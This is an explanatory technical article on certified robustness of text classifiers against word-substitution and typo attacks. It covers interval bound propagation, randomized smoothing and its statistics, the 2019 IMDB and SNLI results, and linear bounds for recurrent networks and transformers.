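# Certified robustness for language models: proven limits on how far changes to a text can change a prediction

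## What a robustness certificate for text guarantees

Certified robustness is a branch of machine learning in which researchers try to prove how a classifier behaves when someone alters its input. A text classifier is a program that gives a text a label, such as positive or negative for a film review, spam or legitimate for an email, or harmful or harmless for a request to a chatbot. A robustness certificate is a proof that the label of one particular text stays the same under every alteration in a stated set. The set may contain every way of replacing words with listed synonyms, or every way of inserting, deleting or replacing up to three words. Researchers had proofs of this kind for simple linear classifiers in the 2000s. Proofs for neural networks that read text came in 2019 and used methods first built for images.

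In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network in the ordinary way to tell positive from negative film reviews on IMDB. The network correctly labelled a review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative. Replacing "found" with "discovered" made the network label the review positive, although the reviewer's opinion of the film was the same.

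There are too many permitted combinations of word swaps to rule out such errors by testing each one. A review with 33 replaceable words and eight alternatives for each has more than 10^31 variants. Under the rules that Jia and colleagues set, the median for IMDB reviews is 10^31 and the largest count is 10^271. Testing every variant of the median review at a billion a second would take about 300 trillion years.

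Jia and colleagues used a cleverer search, a genetic algorithm that keeps a pool of altered reviews and repeatedly changes and recombines them to look for one that causes an error. A single error shows that a prediction is fragile, but a failed search leaves the question open, because a better search might have succeeded. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting cycle, in which a defence holds against the known attacks until somebody devises a new one.

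### Robust accuracy and its two limits

The perturbation set of a text x, B(x), contains x and all the altered versions that a guarantee is meant to cover. For synonym swaps, each position i has a list S(x, i) of allowed words, and B(x) holds every text that takes one word from each list. Jia and colleagues drew their lists from a map of word meanings that keeps antonyms apart, and dropped any replacement to which a language model gave a much lower probability in that context. Other perturbation sets limit the number of changes. They may contain all texts that differ from x at up to r positions (the Hamming distance), or all texts within r insertions, deletions and substitutions (the edit distance). The certified radius of x is the largest r for which someone can prove that the prediction is the same for every text in the set.

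Robust accuracy is the share of test texts that a model classifies correctly under every change in the perturbation set. This is the number one would like to have, and it is usually too costly to compute. Two other numbers enclose it. Certified accuracy counts only the texts for which somebody has proved correctness on all of B(x), so it can fall short of robust accuracy and never exceeds it. Accuracy under attack counts the texts still classified correctly after a particular attack. It can be too high, because the attack may have missed something. For one model, one set of test texts and one perturbation set,

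certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ clean accuracy,

where clean accuracy is the share of unaltered texts that the model gets right.

Robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, so the closer these two are, the more precisely we know it. Jia and colleagues' best IMDB network, which they trained to be certifiable, had a certified accuracy of 74.2% and an accuracy of 75.0% under the genetic attack. Its robust accuracy is therefore known to within one percentage point. They trained another network of the same design on randomly altered reviews, a common remedy known as data augmentation, and it had a certified accuracy of 0.3% and an accuracy of 35.2% under attack. Its robust accuracy could be nearly anything up to 35.2%, and we cannot tell from these figures alone whether the attack or the proof method was weak.

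Proving robustness can also be faster than searching for an attack. On 1,000 reviews, computing the certificates for the best network took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took more than 3 hours.

### Bounding the worst case

One route to a proof starts from training. Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters θ to make its average loss small, the loss being a number that measures how wrong the model is on an example. Robust optimization puts the worst altered version in place of the example itself:

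minimise over θ: the sum, over training examples (x, y), of max { loss(θ; x′, y) : x′ in B(x) }.

Here y is the correct label. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made this min-max problem the main object of study for image classifiers, and traced such formulations back through robust optimization to the statistician Abraham Wald.

The inner maximum runs over the same 10^31 texts as before, so a trainer has to approximate it. An attack finds some bad x′, which gives a value at or below the true maximum, so a model can do well against that value and still fail on a text that the attack never reached. A proof needs an upper bound U(θ; x, y) on the maximum that is quick to compute. Training then minimises the sum of these bounds. At test time the same calculation serves as the certificate. If the bound shows that the correct label still scores higher than every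 other label, every text in B(x) receives the correct label.

One way to compute U is interval bound propagation, which carries a lower and an upper limit for every number through the network. Such methods need access to the model's internals and a separate rule for every kind of operation in it. If U is loose, the method can fail to certify a text even when the model is stable on it.

### Voting over random copies

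Randomized smoothing avoids the internals altogether. It takes any base classifier f, makes many randomly altered copies of the input, runs f on each, and returns the most frequent label. Write p(c | x) for the probability that f gives the label c to a random copy of x. The smoothed classifier g is then

g(x) = the label c with the largest p(c | x).

The modern form of the certificate comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), which added Gaussian noise to the pixels of images. Lecuyer and colleagues had already proved a guarantee with tools from differential privacy, and Li and colleagues had improved it, but both results understated how robust the smoothed classifier g was. Cohen and colleagues proved the first tight guarantee, meaning that nobody can certify a larger radius from the label probabilities under the noise alone.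 Their theorem doesn't depend on how the base classifier f works inside, so the method carries over to networks far too large for layer-by-layer bounds.

Randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise does not carry over to text unchanged, because adding a Gaussian number to a word is meaningless and inserting a word changes the length of the input. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) supplied a framework for arbitrary random alterations, including discrete ones. Methods for text usually swap, mask or delete words at random.

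### The overlap argument

Why should a vote over random copies be stable? Take an original text x and an altered text x′. Let P be the probability distribution of the random copies of x, and Q that of the copies of x′. Many copies can arise from either text. Suppose the two distributions share all but a fraction D of their probability:

sum over all copies z of min(P(z), Q(z)) = 1 − D.

Statisticians call D the total variation distance. Now fix a label c. The base classifier gives that label to some collection of copies, and p(c | x) is the probability of the collection under P, while p(c | x′) is its probability under Q. The shared part contributes equally to both. Only the unshared part can make them differ, and it has size D. So for every label,

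|p(c | x) − p(c | x′)| ≤ D.

If changing x to x′ lowers the probability of the top label A by at most D, and p(A | x) > 1/2 + D, then p(A | x′) > 1/2 and A remains the top label. A certificate for a whole perturbation set uses the largest D for any x′ in the set.

Suppose the noise masks each word independently with probability 0.9. If x′ differs from x in one word, that word stays visible in 10% of the copies. In the other 90%, the two texts yield the same masked copies, so D = 0.1 and any prediction with a top score above 0.6 is certified. If r words differ, all of them are masked with probability 0.9^r, so D = 1 − 0.9^r, which is 0.19 for two words and 0.47 for six. At seven words D exceeds 1/2, and no prediction can be certified, however high its score.

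*RobustMask* (2025), a defence for systems that rank documents, is based on a similar intuition that if enough words are masked and few are altered, a copy is unlikely to show all the altered ones. The overlap proof is stricter because it counts every copy that shows even one altered word as misclassified, although the base classifier may well label many of those copies correctly.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) prove a slightly more general form of the argument in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*. The top label is safe whenever its lead over the runner-up exceeds 2D, since its score can fall by at most D and the runner-up's can rise by at most D. This condition is the same as before when there are two labels, but it can certify more when there are more labels. For example, a top score of 0.5 against a runner-up at 0.1 is safe for any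 D below 0.2, while the rule based on one half would certify nothing.

They also prove a converse for noise added to images. If a type of noise protects every possible base classifier whenever the lead exceeds some δ, then D is at most δ. So a guarantee that assumes nothing about the base classifier requires P and Q to overlap, and the limit on D is known to within a factor of two. Tighter bounds use the ratio of P to Q for each noisy copy, whereas D is a single total over all copies.

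Most of the work in designing a smoothing certificate therefore goes into choosing the noise and calculating D, or a closely related quantity, for the perturbation set. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes a smoothing guarantee in general terms as a distance between probability distributions and a rule that turns the observed scores into a permitted distance. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) conclude that the noise used for text need not match the attack. Random deletion alone can also certify against insertions and substitutions, because deleting words from two different texts often leaves the same remainder.

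### Estimating the vote from samples

The argument so far assumes that the score p(A | x) is known. Computing it exactly means summing over every pattern of kept and deleted words, and random deletion can produce about 10^30 of these for a text of 100 words. In practice, one draws N random copies and counts the votes. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) explains that the resulting certificate is probabilistic because it uses a lower confidence bound for the score instead of the score itself.

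The usual bound is that of Clopper and Pearson, from 1934, which *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) identifies as the one in the procedure of Cohen and colleagues. Suppose k of the N copies vote for A, and choose an error rate a. The bound is the value of p at which a result of k or more votes would have probability exactly a. Any smaller p would make the observed count more surprising than the error rate allows. When all N votes agree the calculation is short. The probability of N votes out of N is p^N, and setting p^N = a gives

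lower bound = a^(1/N).

The table applies this at a = 0.01. Its last column uses the earlier example, in which the noise masks each word with probability 0.9.

| Copies N, all in agreement | Lower bound on the score | D must stay below | Altered words covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.631 | 0.131 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.955 | 0.455 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.495 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 0.9995 | 0.4995 | 6 |

Ten unanimous votes are weak evidence because they are compatible with a true score of 0.63, which allows little change to the text. A thousand votes certify nearly the largest radius possible with this noise. Ten thousand add nothing in this case, although they can help when votes are split or another kind of noise allows larger radii.

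Cohen and colleagues draw a small sample to pick the candidate label and a separate, larger one to bound its score, because using the same votes for both would bias the bound upwards. If the bound is at or below one half, the procedure abstains. They used 100 copies for the choice and 100,000 for the bound at an error rate of 0.001, which took 110 seconds per full-size image on 2019 hardware. For text, Huang and colleagues used 1,000 copies to predict and 4,000 to certify, with RoBERTa, a mid-sized pretrained language model, as the base classifier. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, still give 2,000 runs of the model per input as a representative figure.

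### How certain the certificate is

An interval certificate is deterministic, so if the arithmetic is right, the prediction is constant on B(x). A smoothing certificate depends on random copies of the text. At error rate a, the procedure issues a false certificate with probability at most a. Over 1,000 texts at a = 0.001, the expected number of false certificates is at most one. Drawing more copies can lower the error rate.

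The guarantee is also limited to the ideal smoothed classifier g, which nobody can run exactly. A deployed system takes a vote over a limited number of copies and can abstain when the result is close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker inside the certified radius may still force abstentions by pushing the vote towards an even split, even though g's label stays the same.

Zargarbashi and colleagues deliberately weaken the guarantee to save computation. Their method replaces the certificate with a quick test that needs only one run of the model. They tune the test on a few hundred unlabelled inputs so that, on average over future inputs, it wrongly approves at most a chosen share, 5% by default. An approval is wrong if an alteration has flipped the label. On AG News, a collection of news items in four topics, the full smoothing certificate covered 89.3% of the texts at one edit,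 while the quick test, which covers only insertions, approved 70.7%. At three edits, the figures were 61.8% and 23.9%. Because the error limit is an average, it gives little assurance about any single text, and the error can exceed 5% in a rare class. The test may be acceptable for monitoring a large stream of inputs, but it is a poor basis for trusting one important decision.

The term "exact" can mislead because it has two meanings in this area. Cullen and colleagues call interval methods "exact" because they don't use sampling. Cohen and colleagues use "exact" only for methods that always determine whether a harmful alteration exists, and they call interval methods "conservative". By their definition, nearly every certificate for text is conservative. It is sound, so a certified prediction is stable up to the stated error rate, but it is incomplete, so failure to certify a prediction is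 not evidence of weakness.

### Stability and correctness

A certificate compares the prediction on x with the predictions on its neighbours, without using the true label. Cullen and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that gives every input the same label with a score of 0.75. Its prediction is certified for every input, but the classifier is useless. Certified accuracy accounts for this by counting only the texts whose certified label is also correct, but calculating it requires the true labels, which researchers have for a benchmark and an operator lacks for a new message.

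An attacker may also have altered the message before the operator receives it. Cullen and colleagues stress that altered texts can earn certificates too, and conclude that a certificate does not show whether an attack has taken place. They are right, but a certificate on a received text is still useful. Suppose the attacker could make at most r changes, and the prediction is the same for every text that r changes could have turned into the received one. The unknown original is one of those texts, so the attack did not change the prediction. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that the operator must check the changes in reverse. If the attacker inserts words, the operator must check the texts produced by deleting words from the received one. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who makes more than r changes, who can produce a text that is certified with the wrong label.

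The guarantee also depends on the choice of perturbation set. Huang and colleagues describe edit distance as a syntactic stand-in for the real goal, sameness of meaning, and synonym lists are a stand-in as well. One of the altered IMDB reviews that Jia and colleagues print changes "really bad" to "really wicked", which some readers would take as praise. A classifier can be certified over that set only if it calls both versions negative.

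## Training with interval bounds against synonym substitution

Two papers brought interval bound propagation from images to text in 2019. Jia and colleagues trained networks to stay correct when any number of words are replaced by synonyms. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, allowed only a few word or character substitutions per text, so they could check some of their results by testing every altered text. Both groups trained their networks using an upper bound U on the worst-case loss. This bound can be calculated by hand from a list of synonyms.

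### Choosing the substitutes

Jia and colleagues adapted their substitutes from the 2018 work that introduced the genetic attack. A network reads each word as a word vector, a list of numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts ordinarily get similar vectors, so "good" ends up close to "bad". Counter-fitting moves the vectors of synonyms closer together and those of antonyms further apart. A word's substitutes are its nearest neighbours among the counter-fitted vectors, up to eight within a fixed distance, so many words have fewer than eight or none.

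The language-model filter computes the probability of the passage from six words before the replaced word to six words after it. A replacement stays on the list if it lowers the logarithm of that probability by no more than 5, which means dividing the probability by at most about 150. Jia and colleagues applied this filter only in testing and trained the networks against all the neighbours, which is a harder task.

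The original attack swapped words one at a time and looked up the neighbours of the current word, so a word could change several times and drift from its original meaning. One swap could also determine whether another was allowed. These rules make the perturbation set hard to define and even harder to prove anything about. Jia and colleagues instead fixed each word's list of substitutes in advance from the original text and allowed one replacement per position. They also deleted every word outside the 50,000-word vocabulary of the counter-fitted vectors, because those words have no substitutes and a network could have been certified by relying on them.

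If all synonyms had the same vector, swapping them could never change a prediction, but words with different meanings would also end up sharing a vector. If one word is a neighbour of a second and the second of a third, all three must share a vector, even if the first and third mean different things. Jia and colleagues found that one of the resulting groups contains 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A network that cannot distinguish these words is useless for judging reviews. Of the remaining words, 79% have no neighbours at all. The network instead has to keep the words distinct and learn to depend little on the differences between neighbours.

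### Drawing a box around the word vectors

Write φ(w) for the vector of a word w, and φ(w)_j for its j-th number. For position i in the text, the calculation starts from the limits

lower limit = the smallest φ(w)_j over all w in S(x, i),
upper limit = the largest φ(w)_j over all w in S(x, i).

These limits describe the smallest box, with sides parallel to the axes, that contains the vectors of all the permitted words at that position. A review of 200 words gives 200 boxes, and every combination of swaps corresponds to one point in each box. The calculation uses at most nine vectors per position, however many combinations there are.

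The limits then pass through the network, with one rule for each kind of operation. A linear layer computes a weighted sum a·v + c. If the input box has centre m and half-widths r, then

new centre = a·m + c, new half-width = |a|·r,

where |a| holds the absolute values of the weights. Functions that only rise, such as the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, can be applied to the two limits separately. For a product of two uncertain numbers, one multiplies the limits in all four combinations and keeps the smallest and the largest result. With one number in [−1, 2] and the other in [3, 4], the products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the result lies in [−4, 8].

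Attention layers, which weigh the words of a text against each other, also need a rule for the softmax. This function turns scores into positive shares that add up to one. The share of word c is largest when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible:

upper limit = exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + sum over other words j of exp(l_j)),

where l and u are the lower and upper limits of the scores. The lower limit swaps the roles. Images had needed only the rules for linear layers and rising functions. Jia and colleagues added those for products and softmax.

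At the end, each label has a lower and an upper bound on its score. The text is certified if the correct label's lower bound is above the upper bounds of all other labels. U is the loss computed with the correct label's score at its lower bound and all other scores at their upper bounds.

### How the box can hide a robust prediction

Each rule is exact for its operation if the inputs vary independently. They rarely vary independently inside a network, because many numbers depend on the same words. For example, if t lies between 0 and 1, then t − t is always 0, but the interval rule gives [−1, 1] because it treats the two copies of t as unrelated.

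The same loss occurs at the input. Suppose a text consists of one word with the vector (1, 0.4), and its only substitute has the vector (0.8, 0). The network computes the score 2a − b − 1.4 from the two coordinates a and b, and labels the text "positive" if the score is above zero. The original word scores 2 − 0.4 − 1.4 = 0.2, and the substitute scores 1.6 − 0 − 1.4 = 0.2. The swap does not change the score, so the prediction is robust.

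The box runs from 0.8 to 1 in a and from 0 to 0.4 in b. Its centre, (0.9, 0.2), scores 0.2, and the half-width of the score range is 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.4, so scores in the box lie between −0.2 and 0.6. The lower limit comes from the corner (0.8, 0.4), which combines the low a of one word with the high b of the other. No permitted word has that vector, but the proof has to cover every point in the box, so the text gets no certificate.

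Suppose a layer computes 2a − b for each word before the box is drawn. Both words get 1.6, so the box is a single point, the lower limit of the score is 0.2, and the text is certified. If the box is drawn before the layer, 2a − b ranges from 1.2 to 2.0 and the lower limit is again −0.2. The network is the same in both cases, and the limits differ only because the proof replaces the words with a box at a different step.

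Jia and colleagues started from fixed vectors with 300 coordinates, passed each through a linear layer and a ReLU, and drew the box around the results. The layer is trained with the rest of the network, so it can learn to rotate and squeeze the vectors until synonyms fit into a tight box. The box can be drawn after this layer because the network still handles each word separately. Once the network mixes information from several words, there are too many combinations to list. Without the layer, or with the box in front of it, they could not train a CNN to more than 52.2% certified accuracy on their development reviews, which is close to what guessing between the two labels would give. After robust training, the boxes were narrower than those around the original vectors for 78.2% of the words with substitutes, compared with 54.5% after ordinary training.

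### Training on the upper bound

A network with small U for every training text would be both accurate and certifiable. Jia and colleagues minimise a mixture of the ordinary loss and the bound,

(1 − k) × loss(θ; x, y) + k × U(θ; x, y),

summed over the training texts. The weight k starts at 0 and rises to 0.8 for the film reviews. Every rule above consists of ordinary arithmetic, so the usual training procedure can adjust the parameters to lower U just as it lowers the loss.

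Training also starts with small boxes. A factor s shrinks each box towards the original word's vector, and s grows steadily from 0 (ordinary training) to 1 (the full box). For the CNN, this took 40 passes through the training data, followed by more training with full boxes. Using full boxes from the beginning reduced the CNN's certified accuracy on 1,000 development reviews from 72.5% to 67.6%. For a simpler network that averages word vectors, certified accuracy fell from 68.8% to 46.6%.

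The other figures complicate this apparently strong support for gradual widening. With k fixed and full boxes from the start, the averaging network reached 66.3%, so most of the damage disappeared. For the CNN, fixing k and widening the box gave the best result, 74.5%. The order in which k and the box size increase clearly matters, but one figure per combination on 1,000 reviews is weak evidence for any particular schedule.

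One pass of robust training took two to four times as long as an ordinary pass, but the certificates are quick to compute afterwards.

### The 2019 results

Besides the IMDB reviews, Jia and colleagues used SNLI, a task of deciding whether a premise sentence implies a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it or does neither. The attacker could alter only the hypothesis. "Bag of words" in the table is a network that averages or adds up word vectors and ignores their order. The CNN, or convolutional network, processes short runs of neighbouring words. The LSTM processes one word at a time and keeps a memory of earlier words, and the attention model compares the words of the two sentences. Data augmentation added four randomly altered copies of each text.

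| Task and model | Training | Accuracy under genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag of words | ordinary | 9.6% | 0.8% |
| | data augmentation | 34.6% | 3.5% |
| | interval bounds | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| IMDB, CNN | ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| | data augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| | interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| IMDB, LSTM | ordinary | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| | data augmentation | 33.0% | 0.0% |
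| | interval bounds | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| SNLI, bag of words | ordinary | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| | data augmentation | 68.5% | 7.7% |
| | interval bounds | 75.0% | 72.7% |
| SNLI, attention | ordinary | 40.3% | 1.4% |
| | data augmentation | 70.8% | 1.4% |
| | interval bounds | 73.7% | 72.4% |

On IMDB, accuracy under attack is roughly twice as high with interval training as with data augmentation. On SNLI the advantage is only 3 to 6.5 percentage points. A hypothesis is much shorter than a review, so a handful of randomly perturbed copies covers more of the perturbation set. The main gain from interval training on SNLI is in certified accuracy, which rises from a few per cent to over 72%.

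Robust training lowered the CNN's clean accuracy from 89% to 81%, and that of the bag-of-words model on SNLI from 83% to 79%. Overfitting cannot explain the CNN's drop, because the robust CNN classified only 86% of its own training reviews correctly, a smaller share than the ordinary CNN got right on reviews it had never seen. Making the network deeper or wider did not help. Jia and colleagues suspected that better optimisation or tighter bounds would help, and later work partly supports this.

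The remaining errors also differed in kind, because small changes to many words no longer added up to a wrong answer. Against the ordinary CNN, the attack sometimes needed to change about 15 words before the label flipped. Against the robust CNN, it either succeeded with a couple of changes or failed. Most successes were on reviews where the network's confidence in the correct label had been low from the start. That confidence had exceeded 70% in only 14% of successful attacks, compared with 92% for ordinary training and 87% for data augmentation.

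### Allowing only a few swaps

A box around every position covers an attacker who replaces every replaceable word at once. If the attacker may change only δ symbols, this is far too generous, and Huang and colleagues found a tighter shape. List every text that differs from x by one permitted swap, and let d_1, d_2 and so on be the resulting changes to the vector of the whole text. With up to δ swaps at different positions, the vector is x plus the sum of up to δ of these changes. For exactly δ swaps one can write

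x + d_1 + … + d_δ = the average of x + δ·d_1, …, x + δ·d_δ.

So every permitted text is an average of the points x + δ·d_m, with x included when there are fewer than δ swaps. These averages form a simplex, a solid with one corner for x and one for each single swap. The number of corners grows only with the number of single swaps, while the number of texts grows exponentially with δ. Huang and colleagues send every corner through the first layer, take the smallest and largest value of each output, and use ordinary intervals for the remaining layers.

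The experiments used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which consists of sentences from film reviews, and AG News. Synonyms came from a paraphrase database. For typos, each character had one possible replacement, a neighbouring key on an American keyboard. With three typos, a single SST sentence can have up to 1,436,026 variants. Testing them all one by one is just about feasible and gives the true robust accuracy. The other columns show clean accuracy and accuracy under HotFlip, a fast attack that uses the network's gradients to choose its swaps. Adversarial training means training on the altered texts that HotFlip finds.

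| Training (SST, three swaps) | Typos: clean | Typos: under HotFlip | Typos: all variants | Synonyms: clean | Synonyms: under HotFlip | Synonyms: all variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| Data augmentation | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% | 85.4% | 72.7% | 71.6% |
| Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| Interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

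The typo results show that testing a model with an attack can greatly overstate its robustness. Under the HotFlip attack, the adversarially trained network is more accurate than the interval-trained one, 74.9% to 73.1%. When every variant is tested, the adversarially trained network falls to 25.8%, while the interval-trained one stays at 73.1%. For example, HotFlip failed to flip the label of "you've seen them a million times", but a full search found that changing "seen" to "sern" flips it.

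Interval training helps much less against synonym substitution, where it gains 1.9 points of robust accuracy over adversarial training but loses 3.3 points of clean accuracy. The synonym lists are short, and no sentence has more than 5,136 variants. For someone who faces only a few synonym swaps on short sentences, testing an ordinary network on every variant may be the better choice. On AG News with two typos, where a text can have up to 260,282 variants, interval training again had higher robust accuracy than adversarial training, at 87.1% against 81.6%.

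Huang and colleagues also tested whether interval bounds get tighter when synonyms have closer word vectors. They switched to counter-fitted vectors and kept the rest of the method the same. This raised the number of SST sentences that the bounds could certify by up to 33.2%, with the largest gain for a normally trained network and a single synonym substitution.

### Why long recurrent computations loosen the bounds

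A word passes through only a few operations in a shallow CNN, but in an LSTM the first word of a 300-word review passes through 300 rounds of multiplication and addition, and any looseness in the bounds carries from each round into the next. Jia and colleagues' LSTM has the lowest certified accuracy of their three IMDB networks. Its accuracy under attack is only 1.7 points above that, so the final bounds are fairly tight. The LSTM is a weaker classifier, however, because training was limited to parameters that keep the bounds narrow over hundreds of steps.

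Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, give a precise account of how the slack builds up. Their simplest case goes back to the founder of interval arithmetic, Ramon Moore. Suppose the memory consists of two numbers p and q, and each step replaces them by

0.6p + 0.6q and 0.6q − 0.6p.

This turns the point (p, q) by 45 degrees and moves it 15% closer to zero. If p and q start anywhere between −1 and 1, the memory after two steps is exactly (0.72q, −0.72p), so both numbers lie within ±0.72. The interval rules give ±1.2 after one step and ±1.44 after two. After 20 steps, the true range is about ±0.04 and the interval range is about ±38. The interval box must keep its sides parallel to the axes, so it has to grow to contain the turned box, and the next step starts from this larger box.

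Xie and Alanwar measured the same effect in ordinarily trained LSTMs and GRUs, a related type of recurrent network. The interval limits grew by a factor of roughly 1.2 to 2.3 per word, while the real effect of a small disturbance shrank. Within 25 to 44 words, the limits on the effect of one word spanned half the range of values the memory could hold.

Recurrence is not fatal in itself. Jia and colleagues trained an LSTM to report whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same, with the attacker free to replace everything in between. It reached 100% certified accuracy, though on sequences of at most ten words. Newer designs such as Mamba and the minGRU avoid the turning altogether. Each number h in their memory follows its own rule,

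new h = a × old h + u,

where a lies between 0 and 1, and both a and u depend on the current words but not on the memory. Multiplying by a positive number keeps the lower limit below the upper one, and no number mixes with another. Xie and Alanwar prove that, once one has limits for a and u, this recurrence adds no further slack, however long the text is. All the looseness comes from computing a and u.

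### Gains since 2019

The largest reported gain comes from the word vectors. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, train the vectors directly to make the synonym boxes small. For a word w, let D(w) be the largest distance to any synonym along each coordinate, added up over the coordinates. Their loss is

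D(w) − (average of min(d(w, v), α) over randomly chosen words v) + α,

where d(w, v) is the distance between two words, also added up over coordinates. Minimising D(w) alone would pull chains of synonyms together until "good" met "bad", the same failure as merging them into one symbol. The middle term pushes unrelated words apart until they are α = 10 away from each other, and then leaves them alone.

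Adding this to interval training raised certified accuracy from 76.73% to 84.78% on IMDB, from 88.72% to 93.66% on Yelp reviews, and from 69.15% to 76.95% on SST-2, a two-label version of the sentiment treebank. Even a network with ordinary training, stopped after one pass through the data, reached 72.37% on IMDB with these vectors. The baseline is Wang and colleagues' own interval-trained CNN, which is larger and better tuned than the one from 2019. They list Jia and colleagues' CNN at 67.83% on IMDB, whereas the original paper reports 74.2%, so the two evaluations evidently differ and 84.78% should not be compared directly with 74.2%. Still, a network with 84.78% certified accuracy must classify at least that share of unaltered reviews correctly, and the robust CNN from 2019 classified only 81% correctly.

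Training for longer and widening the boxes more gradually also helps. Xie and Alanwar first trained Mamba on IMDB for 8,000 steps, widening the boxes by a constant factor at each step, and got 60.0% clean and 48.0% certified accuracy. With 21,000 steps and the steady widening used by Jia and colleagues, Mamba reached 82.1% and 76.1%, and the minGRU network reached 84.0% and 75.7%. These figures are averages over three runs. The perturbation set was larger than in 2019, so comparing the certified figures with the old 74.2% if anything understates the improvement. The loss in clean accuracy has shrunk only a little. The same Mamba network with ordinary training gets 88.2%, about six points more, and trains in 2.5 minutes instead of 72.

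The same work extends the guarantee to reviews preceded by a long stretch of unrelated text, whose words the attacker may also swap. After 1,024 words of neutral text, Mamba's certified accuracy fell from 76.1% to 69.5% and the minGRU's from 75.7% to 61.1%. If the guarantee has to hold for any number of repetitions of such a passage, the minGRU's certified accuracy is only 11.1%. This happens because the networks were trained on reviews of at most 512 words. Some parts of the memory change so slowly that their bounds stay narrow over 512 words and widen only much later, so they barely affect U during training. When Xie and Alanwar added a bound for unlimited repetitions to the loss and capped how long the memory can last, the minGRU's certified accuracy for any number of repetitions rose to 72.2%, with a clean accuracy of 83.7%. The same changes cut Mamba's average clean accuracy to 72.2%.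 All these networks are small, with two layers, and the repeated passage has to be known in advance.

Another line of work replaces intervals with limits on how steeply the output can change. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) penalises large first derivatives during training. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a penalty on second derivatives, which measure curvature. If M_j limits the slope in coordinate j and T_jk the curvature, then changing the input by amounts δ_j changes the output by at most

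sum of M_j|δ_j| + ½ × sum of T_jk|δ_j||δ_k|.

The formula is correct, but M_j limits the slope everywhere, so the first sum is a valid bound on its own and the second can only loosen it. Less curvature may still make a network harder to attack. On IMDB, a bidirectional LSTM trained this way had 88.4% clean accuracy, and 85.6% of the reviews it classified correctly were still classified correctly under the genetic attack. Interval training gave 77.6% and 67.8%. Bouri and colleagues call such attack results "certified robust accuracy", but accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on robustness. For the LSTM, they also compute the derivative limits only at the last word in each direction, which does not bound how much swaps of earlier words may already have changed its memory.

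Network depth remains the main obstacle. All the certified results above are for networks with few layers. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) applied interval bounds to BERT, a pretrained transformer with a dozen or more layers. The bounds widened exponentially with each layer and yielded no usable certificate.

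## Tighter bounds for transformer classifiers

A transformer is a neural network whose self-attention layers update each word's vector using the vectors of all the words in the text. A layer computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v from each word's vector. The score of word j for word i is the dot product of q_i and k_j, divided by a constant. A softmax turns the scores for word i into positive weights that sum to 1, and the new vector for word i is the weighted sum of all the values v_j.

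If an attacker may alter one word, its query, key and value all become uncertain. The attention layer then multiplies uncertain numbers twice, first queries by keys and then attention weights by values. These numbers vary together because they depend on the same altered word, but the interval rules treat them as independent. Suppose the altered input is a number x between 0 and 1, the query is x and the key is 1 − x. Their product is at most 0.25, at x = 0.5. The interval rule multiplies the largest query by the largest key and gives an upper bound of 1, even though the key is always 0 when the query is 1.

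The next layer starts from these widened intervals and widens them again. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, measured this effect in transformers that classify Yelp reviews. They looked for the largest distance that one word's vector can move with the prediction proved unchanged. With intervals, that distance averaged 0.00031 for a one-layer transformer, 0.00000022 for two layers and 0.0000000007 for three. Each added layer made the average distance more than 300 times smaller.

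### Linear bounds

Shi and colleagues give every number z in the network a lower and an upper limit that depend on the input:

a·x + b ≤ z ≤ a′·x + b′,

where x holds the vectors of the altered words. This technique is called linear relaxation. Because the limits are functions of x, they can cancel. The previous section's example, a number between 0 and 1 minus itself, now gives exactly 0 instead of [−1, 1], because each copy of x has the function x as both its limits.

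Weighted sums of linear functions are again linear, but products need a new rule. Suppose p lies between l_p and u_p, and r between l_r and u_r. Then neither (p − l_p)(r − l_r) nor (p − l_p)(u_r − r) can be negative. Multiplying out gives

l_r·p + l_p·r − l_p·l_r ≤ p·r ≤ u_r·p + l_p·r − l_p·u_r.

Both bounds on the product are planes, so substituting the linear bounds of p and r into them still gives linear functions of the input. Shi and colleagues prove that no other bounding plane has a smaller average gap to the product over the permitted range.

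They break the softmax into exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and a product. The exponential curve bends upwards, so the straight line between its end points lies above it and every tangent lies below it. The same holds for the reciprocal of a positive number. The tangent to the exponential must stay positive over the whole range, because otherwise the lower bound on the sum could reach zero and the reciprocal would have no upper bound.

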